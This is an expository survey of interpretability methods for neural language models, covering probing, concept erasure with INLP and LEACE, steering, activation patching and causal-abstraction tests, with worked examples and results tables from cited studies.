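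Llama-3.1-8B seems to calculate with ordinary numbers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation that holds the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. A circle of twelve months couldn't distinguish them.

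The circle was present at the month's name. At the end of the prompt, where the model works out its answer, the circle didn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined its two inputs at layer 18. So this model's arithmetic relies on a different structure.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) give opposing evidence. Using the same model, they drew one smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and another through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. Moving an activation along the first curve from Monday to Thursday made the model's answer pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump.

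These experiments took place at layer 28, close to the output, where an activation largely determines the answer directly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the activation around the circle at layer 2 instead. The output barely changed near each day's position but changed quickly between days, as if the circle were divided into seven separate regions.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days stand for anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle holds the time of day. But clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted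 by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The evidence therefore supports the claim that positions on the circle stand for days, but not that the positions between them stand for times of day.

The same study shows why the test for equivalent states needs a careful baseline. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web passages that end in the name of a day. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so these figures give little sign of a single state for "Monday". When they replaced the day in each passage with each of the other six, they found that the seven activations for each passage had shifted together. After they subtracted each passage's average,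 the scatter fell to 0.23, and the days formed seven clear clusters.

### A linear match with a physical system

Yao, Polesello and colleagues combine the tests for items and relations into one definition in *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026). They call a network's activations structurally isomorphic to a physical system if

z = Ay + ε(y)

Here y lists the physical quantities, such as a storm's central pressure and wind speed, z is the activation, A is a fixed table of weights, and ε is the error. A must give different results for different states of the system, so that different facts lead to different activations. The error must stay small, so that inputs that convey the same fact lead to similar activations. The error must also change little as y changes, so that equal differences in pressure produce nearly equal differences in the activation, whether the storm is weak or strong.

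The definition doesn't require one neuron per quantity. The two neurons that held the sum and difference of latitude and longitude satisfy it, with

A = [1 1; 1 −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. But the definition is strict in another way, because anything in the activation that isn't a linear function of y counts as error. A language model's activation for "Oslo" also contains information about spelling and grammar, so researchers would have to apply the test to a chosen part of the activation. They would also have to choose suitable outside quantities. A circle of weekdays fails the test if y is the number of the day, but can pass if y is the day's position on a circle.

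The definition requires a single linear probe L to recover both the physical state (y ≈ Lz) and its changes over time (Δy ≈ LΔz). Yao and colleagues score the probe by its worst result across conditions, not its average. How strict the bounds are depends on how much error researchers decide to accept.

One study tested image models on satellite pictures of tropical cyclones. The models did well on the usual check, which trains a probe on storms recorded by some weather agencies and tests it on storms recorded by another. But they failed on intense storms, those with a central pressure below 980 hectopascals. Storms at 905 and 915 hectopascals look almost identical from above, and the models produced nearly the same internal state for both. In another case, the clouds spread while the pressure stayed the same, and the probe's estimate changed by more than 30 hectopascals. The usual check missed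 these failures because most recorded storms are moderate, and in moderate storms the appearance of the clouds predicts the pressure well.

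## Removing the information to see whether the network uses it

Researchers usually test Harding's use criterion by removing information about a property from the activations at one layer, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output gets worse. It is hard to remove this information without removing other information too.

Ravichander and colleagues showed why such tests are necessary. Besides networks that saw only the past tense, they trained others only on sentences with singular subjects, so number couldn't help with the task. A probe still correctly read subject number from the simplest of these networks 75.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. When both networks learned their word vectors from scratch, the scores fell to 67.0% and 67.3%.

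The researchers also built a task in which the property was random and had no bearing on the answer. A network had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings, and probes detected it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information and did the task equally well, so spare capacity may be part of why networks carry information the task doesn't require.

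### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear probe with weights w responds only to how far an activation x lies along w. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove a property by subtracting exactly that part:

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

Researchers can remove a linear probe's weight direction w from an activation x by computing x′ = Px, where P = I − wwᵀ/(w · w). This projects x onto the probe's nullspace, the set of activations for which w · x = 0. If the property has several categories, the probe has a weight matrix W with one row per category, and P = I − W⁺W removes all the rows' directions at once (W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W). A new probe can often still find the property along another direction, so researchers train one on the projected activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing. This method is called iterative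 nullspace projection (INLP).

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is a city's distance north of the 40th parallel, and the second is 1 for a cold climate and −1 for a warm one. A researcher trains a probe to separate northern from southern cities, using the smallest weights that give at least 1 for every northern city and at most −1 for every southern one. Those weights are w = (0.5, 0.5).

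| City | Activation | Probe's output | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (3, 1) | 2 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Prague | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cairo | (−1, −1) | −1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Singapore | (−3, −1) | −2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

For Oslo, w · x is 2 and w · w is 0.5, so the projection subtracts 4w, or (2, 2), and leaves (1, −1). The first probe then outputs 0 for every city. A second probe can still tell Oslo from Singapore. Removing its direction as well reduces every city's vector to (0, 0), which also erases the climate information that nobody meant to remove.

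### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed each property from the final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT was right 94% of the time before any removal.

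As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages, except in the second column.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
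| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them meant removing 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and removing that many directions of any kind ruins the activations.

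Elazar and colleagues report almost no rank correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. But raw accuracy is misleading here, because always guessing the most common label already scores 86% on named entities. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats that baseline gives a correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word prediction. This could be chance, since there are only six properties, and the removal also deleted more directions for properties with more categories. The phrase boundary result is therefore better evidence than the correlation, and it shows that a probe can do well on a property that the final prediction step doesn't depend on.

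The kinds of errors BERT made are more informative than their number. In a second experiment, the researchers hid each word so that BERT had to predict it from context. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict words like "rotate" where "and" belonged. In 12,700 positions for determiners, conjunctions and punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. Losing information about parts of speech should cause this kind of mistake, but general damage to the network need not.

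Elazar and colleagues also attached the correct labels to the edited activations and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. It recovered fully for the 12 tags, but only to 74% for grammatical relations. This control is lenient because the labels also help an undamaged network. Adding labels for phrase boundaries raised accuracy to 97%, above the original 94%, so accuracy can return to its starting level even if some damage remains.

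### Removing less with LEACE

INLP removes so many directions because each probe finds only part of the property. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if the average activation is the same for every category, no linear probe can predict the category better than a constant guess. A linear probe's average output for a category is its output at that category's average activation. If those activations are equal, the probe's average output is the same for every category, and any variation around it can only add to the loss. The proof covers convex losses, which include squared error and the usual loss for classifiers.

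Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, makes the averages equal with the formula

r(x) = x − M⁺QM(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations. M rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. Q keeps only the part that varies with the label, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, this one makes the average activation the same for every label with the smallest mean squared change. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

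The choice of removal method changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part-of-speech information. Removing that information with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but removing it with LEACE did the most damage at layer 11 and had only mild effects before layer 8.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the original study on three of its properties and also tested mean projection. For each category, this method removes the direction that runs from the average of the other categories to the category's own average. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hides gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly, which was 94.1% before any information was removed.

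| What the researchers removed | Grammatical relations | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, with INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| The property, with mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| The property, with LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so those INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. Removing grammatical relations with LEACE caused a drop of about 7 points instead of 85. That is still larger than the drop from removing random directions, so BERT does seem to use something correlated with grammatical relations. But the drops from LEACE and mean projection differ by up to 7 points, even though both methods remove nearly everything a linear probe can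 read, so the size of a drop doesn't measure how important the property is.

The random edit used as a control should also be as large as the real one. A few random directions out of 768 usually carry very little of the variation in the activations, while directions that separate categories may carry much more. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore uses random edits with the same energy as the real ones. It also checks whether each removal affects the tasks it should and leaves the others unaffected. BERT passed 8 of 11 checks.

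### When a correlated property goes too

In the example with four cities, suppose the network only classifies cities as cold or warm, and it does this using only the second number, not latitude. After one round of INLP, Oslo's second number is −1 and Singapore's is 1, so the network classifies Oslo as warm and Singapore as cold. A researcher would wrongly conclude from these errors that the network had been using latitude.

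Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the first number alone separates the categories perfectly. The probe gives weight to climate because that widens the gap between the hardest cases, Prague and Cairo. Removing random directions for comparison doesn't reveal the error, because they are no more likely to involve climate than anything else.

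Their check is to apply the same removal to a network that certainly doesn't use the property. They trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using examples that either all contained negation words such as "nobody" and "never" or all lacked them, so the classifiers had no reason to rely on negation. Yet whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, INLP eventually reduced the classifiers to guessing.

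Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. On artificial data where the concept and the task label agreed in 80% of items, a classifier that had ignored the concept began to depend on it partway through INLP. Changing the concept then moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The same thing happens to the cities, whose second number depends partly on latitude after one round.

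LEACE has the same problem. All the northern cities in the example are cold and all the southern ones warm, so making the averages equal for north and south also makes them equal for cold and warm. LEACE would set the second number to 0 for every city. Adding warm northern cities and cold southern ones until latitude and climate are uncorrelated would fix this, because LEACE would then delete only the first number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the activations' covariance with the task label. But if the task label and the property being removed always coincide, no method can remove one and keep the other.

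### What linear removal leaves behind

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors that a linear classifier could sort perfectly into male-biased and female-biased words. After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear classifier was right 49.3% of the time, but a small non-linear network was still right 85.0% of the time. If later layers can use the information that remains, removal may not change the network's output even though the network relies on the property.

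LEACE has the same limit. If a network encoded a value by an activation's distance from some centre, the average activation for every value could lie at that centre, and LEACE would remove nothing. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric form.

Even linear scores can retain some information after LEACE. Suppose three northern cities have the values 2, −1 and −1 along a direction, and three southern cities all have 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE doesn't change the values. But a cut-off at −0.5 classifies five of the six cities correctly, and the AUC is 0.67 if lower values count as northern. LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses, which don't include accuracy or AUC, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out for AUC.

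The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to each group within it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a classifier that can't recover gender across all professions might still recover it among nurses. After any removal, researchers should therefore train new linear and non-linear probes, both on all the data and within each task category.

Non-linear removal methods can do more damage than linear ones. *MANCE* (2026) reduces the damage by restricting each edit to the region that natural activations occupy. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can hide a property from every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

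### When later layers recover the property

A network may also rebuild information that researchers have removed. Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time and trained new probes on all the layers after it. When BERT's input included the words, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points if the edit was in the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points if it was in a deeper layer. The early edits left most of the information about each word intact, from which later layers could presumably recompute the part of speech. The researchers also left BERT's special marker tokens unedited, so some information could have survived there.

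How well later layers recover the removed information depends on the task. When the researchers hid the words and removed the tags from layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy.

To keep later layers from recovering the property, *LEACE* removes it at every layer, a procedure the paper calls concept scrubbing. Researchers fit the edit for the first layer, run the edited activations through the next layer, fit a new edit there, and continue to the last layer. Fitting all the edits on the unedited network could leave some of the property in place, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

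Scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss of the smallest LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 for random directions. These networks clearly depended on something that was removed. But a predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66 on Pythia's data. A network that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that, so scrubbing probably did other damage to Pythia.

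### Whether an absent value means anything

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well several methods edit one property. BERT had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", which depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. Separate probes, trained on data where the number of the subject and the number of the nearest noun were independent, checked each edit. Completeness is how close the probe for the subject came to the intended result, which for removal is complete uncertainty. Selectivity is how little the probe for the other noun changed. Reliability combines them as

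R = 2CS / (C + S)

At the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. RLACE, another linear removal method, scored 0.43 for reliability. A method that uses the same kind of classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation towards the opposite value scored 0.83 for reliability.

Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly partly because every English noun has a grammatical number. An activation without that information may not correspond to any possible sentence, and neither the probes nor BERT's later layers were trained on such activations. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only for concepts that can be absent, such as a symptom of a disease, and not for gender or occupation.

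LEACE takes the part of the activation that varies with latitude and replaces it with its average. Since every city has a latitude, later layers may treat that average as an ordinary latitude. If the network then gives worse answers about Oslo, it could be using a wrong latitude rather than having none.

Wang and colleagues avoid strange activations by not editing them. They calculate how the network's loss would respond to tiny changes in an activation, and what share of that sensitivity lies in the directions a probe uses. If those directions make up 1% of the dimensions but account for 4% of the squared sensitivity, the score is log₂(4/1), or 2. They then subtract the score for a control task with random labels. During the training of two Pythia models, this measure often rose and fell while probe scores stayed high, so it gives information that a probe doesn't. But it covers only tiny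 changes, and a network may not respond to those even if it responds strongly to larger ones, as with the circle of weekdays.

### What each result licenses

Ravichander and colleagues hold that a network that keeps its accuracy without a property doesn't need that property for the task. If removing latitude from one layer of Llama-2 leaves its answers unchanged, researchers can draw that conclusion only if they show that neither linear nor non-linear probes can read latitude from that layer or any later one. The questions must also require latitude, and the test must be large enough to detect a modest drop. Even then, the network might normally use latitude and switch to other information when it is missing. The result also applies only to that layer and those questions. BERT's final prediction step didn't need phrase boundaries, but removing them from some middle layers made BERT less accurate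 at predicting hidden words.

If removing the directions makes the answers worse, and random edits of the same size do less harm, the network relies on something in those directions. To attribute the drop to latitude, researchers also need data in which latitude is uncorrelated with the main other variables that could explain it. They also need to show that the same edit doesn't reduce the accuracy of a network known not to use latitude. The evidence is stronger if the errors are limited to relevant questions, for example if the network gets wrong which city is further north but still answers questions about languages correctly. A drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network treats one activation as 60 degrees north and another as 30. To test that, researchers have to replace one activation with the other and check whether the answers change to match.

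## Swapping the information for another value

Replacing a property's value in a network's activations tests more than removing it, because researchers can predict a particular new answer. Suppose a network names the country a city is in, choosing from 50 countries. If researchers damage its activation for "Oslo" so that it picks one of the 49 wrong countries at random, it will answer "Egypt" about 2% of the time. If they instead replace Oslo's location with Cairo's and the network answers "Egypt" 90% of the time, random damage can't explain the result. Replacement also gives later layers a latitude that they receive in ordinary runs, whereas removal can leave them with a city that has no latitude.

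### Steering and patching

The simplest way to change a value is steering, which adds a chosen vector v to an activation at some strength λ:

h′ = h + λv

Steering moves every activation by the same amount. A push worth 30 degrees south takes Oslo to Cairo's latitude and Cairo to the equator. Researchers can therefore predict which way the answer should move, but they need to know how many degrees a push of a given size is worth to predict the answer itself.

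Activation patching avoids this problem by copying the new value from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activation during that run, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

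A whole component may carry much more than a location, so researchers often patch a single direction. If v has length 1, and h_A and h_B are the activations for the two inputs, the patched activation is

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

The swap gives input B the position along v that input A had, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. "Interchange intervention" is another name for patching a component or direction with its value from a different input.

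### Testing a whole algorithm

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues used such swaps to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers match each of the algorithm's intermediate values to a location in the network, then make the same swap in both and compare the outputs.

Their example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm first computes x + y and then adds z. If one location in the network holds x + y, copying its activation from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should replace 3 with 9. The output should then change from 6 to 9 + 3, or 12.

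The table applies this test to three invented networks, each with two units. All three add correctly.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Output for (1, 2, 3) with unit 1 from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial sum | x + y | z | Unit 1 + unit 2 | 12 |
| Unused copy | x + y | x + y + z | Unit 2 | 6 |
| Full sum | x + y + z | z | Unit 1 | 15 |

A linear probe can read x + y perfectly from every one of these networks. In the full-sum network, it does so by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1. But only the partial-sum network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This result depends on the inputs, because with (4, 5, 3) in place of (4, 5, 6), the full-sum network would also have output 12.

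The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short:

interchange accuracy = swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps

There are 1,000 possible three-digit inputs, which make a million ordered pairs. Over all of these pairs, the partial-sum network scores 100%. The full-sum network scores 10%, because it matches whenever both inputs have the same z. The unused-copy network scores 6.7%, because it matches whenever both inputs have the same x + y. On yes-or-no questions, a swap that does nothing can score much higher, because it can match the algorithm about half the time. Real networks have too many inputs to test every pair, so researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

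If the outputs match for every pair, and the same holds for the location of z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that stays correct when researchers intervene. Some definitions of abstraction require only that the algorithm and the network agree under matching interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't establish where the network represents each value. Geiger and colleagues use a stricter definition, constructive abstraction, which assigns each value in the algorithm a separate set of neurons.

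One test of this method used networks that judged how two sentences containing words such as "every" and "no" are logically related. A version of BERT was right 88.5% of the time, and an LSTM, an older kind of network, was right 46.3% of the time. Swaps showed that BERT partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results, but they revealed no such structure in the LSTM.

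### Searching for the right directions

In the earlier example, two neurons held the sum and difference of latitude and longitude, and their activities for Oslo were 71 and 49. For Cairo, at 30 degrees north and 31 degrees east, they are 61 and −1. Copying only the first neuron's activity from Cairo to Oslo produces 61 and 49, which stands for a point in the North Sea. To change only the latitude, researchers have to convert both activities to latitude and longitude, replace 60 with 30, and convert back, which gives 41 and 19.

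Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns this conversion. In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, an invertible matrix W converts activations to new coordinates, and a matrix D selects the coordinates to swap:

h′ = W⁻¹[(I − D)Wh_target + DWh_source]

The algorithm determines the answer c that each swap should produce. Training adjusts W, but not the network, to minimise the average of −log p(c | h′), where p(c | h′) is the probability that the network gives c after the swap. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on new swaps.

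*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) used the method to trace a fact through GPT-2. GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben met for lunch, and Ben handed the menu to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. Earlier work suggested that GPT-2 computes whether the repeated name came first or second. If so, swapping in the value from a sentence with the opposite order should make GPT-2 predict the wrong name.

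With a single learned direction, interchange accuracy was about 11% just before layer 8 and 69% just after it. Accuracy was 48% for the output of that layer's attention, so the attention seems to supply much of the information. No single part of the attention, or "head", scored above 0% by itself, so a search limited to individual heads would have found nothing.

### Properties that are easy to read but hard to steer

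Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, compared reading and steering on the same directions. They studied hierarchies such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. For each parent, such as Japan, they computed a direction that should mark its members. Their "accuracy" is the share of test items whose activation lies furthest along the correct parent's direction. They measured "causality" by subtracting the correct parent's direction, adding another parent's, and counting how often the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

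They kept whole branches out of training. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then causality.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.57 |
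| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 0.30 |

In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right parent for 80% of organisms but steered the answer for only 12%. They were about as accurate in Llama 3.1 8B, which was much easier to steer. Successful steering depended on the direction used, since random directions of the same size worked only 0.14% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 56% for the real ones on a slightly different test set.

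The causality scores are also lenient, because an edit counts as a success even if the model ranks some third answer first. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent ranked first among all candidates in only 31.1% of cases, up from 1.0% before the edit.

Some edits to a city's country also changed the model's answers about its region and continent. After Sakata and colleagues moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. But when they chose new countries on other continents, the model's answer changed to the new continent in 63% of cases and to the new country in only 30%. The model usually can't have derived the new continent from the new country, because it usually didn't give the new country as its answer. The direction for Morocco probably also pushes answers towards Africa in general.

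In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested probing and steering on four kinds of task, using six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training. Probes reached an AUC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards at every size. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, adding the probe's direction to the activation had no more effect than adding random directions. It made the answers significantly worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one.

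Those five exceptions aren't strong evidence, because about two of 48 would cross the threshold by chance. The early failures are also unsurprising, because the largest model's outputs at first separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.524, and a model that can't do a task is unlikely to use the relevant information. The later failures matter more, because steering still had no detectable effect when that AUC had risen to 0.909. Xun found no effect at any strength tested. But the tasks were narrow, each edit changed only one place in the network, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models was weak by Xun's own rules.

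One reason for such gaps is that the best direction for reading a property may differ from the direction along which the property varies. Suppose an activation is (t + n, n), where t is latitude and n is something unrelated. A probe with weights (1, −1) reads t perfectly. But adding (1, −1) to the activation gives (t + n + 1, n − 1), which raises latitude by 2 and lowers the unrelated value by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises latitude by 1 and changes nothing else. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the property. A failed alignment search is better evidence, because the search looks for directions that change the output, though a second copy of the information elsewhere could still hide the effect.

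### Swaps that work through an inactive pathway

Makelov and colleagues show that a swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit never affects the output. The second unit could affect it but is 0 in every ordinary run, so only the third unit carries x to the output.

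Now suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as it would be if v carried x. The patch took the difference between the runs from the first unit and passed it to the output through the second, a pathway the network never normally uses.

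Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 on the task with two names. In each layer, the feed-forward network computes 3,072 numbers and then combines them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't affect anything later. They call these dimensions disconnected. They searched for the best direction in layer 8, then removed its disconnected part and tried again.

The table gives two scores. The first is the percentage by which the swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A score above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap. The second is how often the model chose the wrong name after the swap, as it should if the swap succeeded.

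| What they swapped | Preference removed (%) | Interchange accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Best direction in it | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Best direction in it | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Swapping one direction within the feed-forward activation removed almost half of the preference, but swapping the whole activation didn't reduce it at all, which makes the first result suspicious. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

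Wu and colleagues reply that the check can reject a good direction. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries x. Yet part of this direction is disconnected, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the swap from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

Their calculation leaves the shortened direction with a length below 1, but the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. After rescaling, the swap gives 5, so the third unit passes the check. The misleading direction also passes, because its remaining part points the same way. The check therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, whichever way it is calculated. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because rotating its hidden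 units would exchange their roles.

Wu and colleagues also regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as finding nothing, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components that each removed half the preference for the right name would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues respond that this preference can halve when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Both points are fair, and they are a good reason to report both the interchange accuracy and the change in preference.

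In another experiment, researchers trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that many directions could pass this test, because a direction only has to make the model return the other fact's answer.

The two groups agree on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' own search reached 70%. They disagree about whether to call the feed-forward result an illusion or a discovery about the network's hidden structure. For a claim about representation, the name matters less than whether ordinary inputs use the pathway, because if they don't, the swap is not evidence about how the network normally finds its answers.

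### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The conversion that an alignment search learns can do the computing itself, just as a probe can. In the full-sum network, the units are x + y + z and z, and the output is unit 1. Suppose the conversion replaces unit 1 with unit 1 minus unit 2, which equals x + y. For (4, 5, 6) the new coordinate is 9. Putting 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3) and converting back adds that run's z, which is 3, and sets unit 1 to 12. Interchange accuracy rises to 100% because the conversion subtracts one run's z and adds the other's, even though the network's output doesn't depend on unit 2. No rotation of the two units could have done this, so allowing only rotations would have prevented the false match.

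Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the conversion can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under a few further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
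- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Under these conditions, the input can be determined from the activation. A flexible enough conversion can therefore compute the algorithm's output after a swap and produce an activation that leads to that output.

In practice, the conversions worked even in networks that couldn't do the task. With non-linear conversions, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with two names in Pythia models with random weights, and over 80% in a small untrained network for comparing pairs of inputs. Conversions limited to rotations followed the larger Pythia model's progress more closely, but they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may have learned part of the task.

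The theorem guarantees that a conversion exists, but not that researchers can use limited data to learn one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear conversion scored poorly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) also links the question of which mappings to allow with generalisation and prediction. Appealing to generalisation is a good reply as long as the test is demanding. The non-linear conversions had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out set wouldn't have revealed their failure on new names.

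Sutter and colleagues recommend linear conversions when researchers have reason to believe the network stores the property linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a conversion's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers can still run the same search on an untrained network to see how much of the score remains without training.

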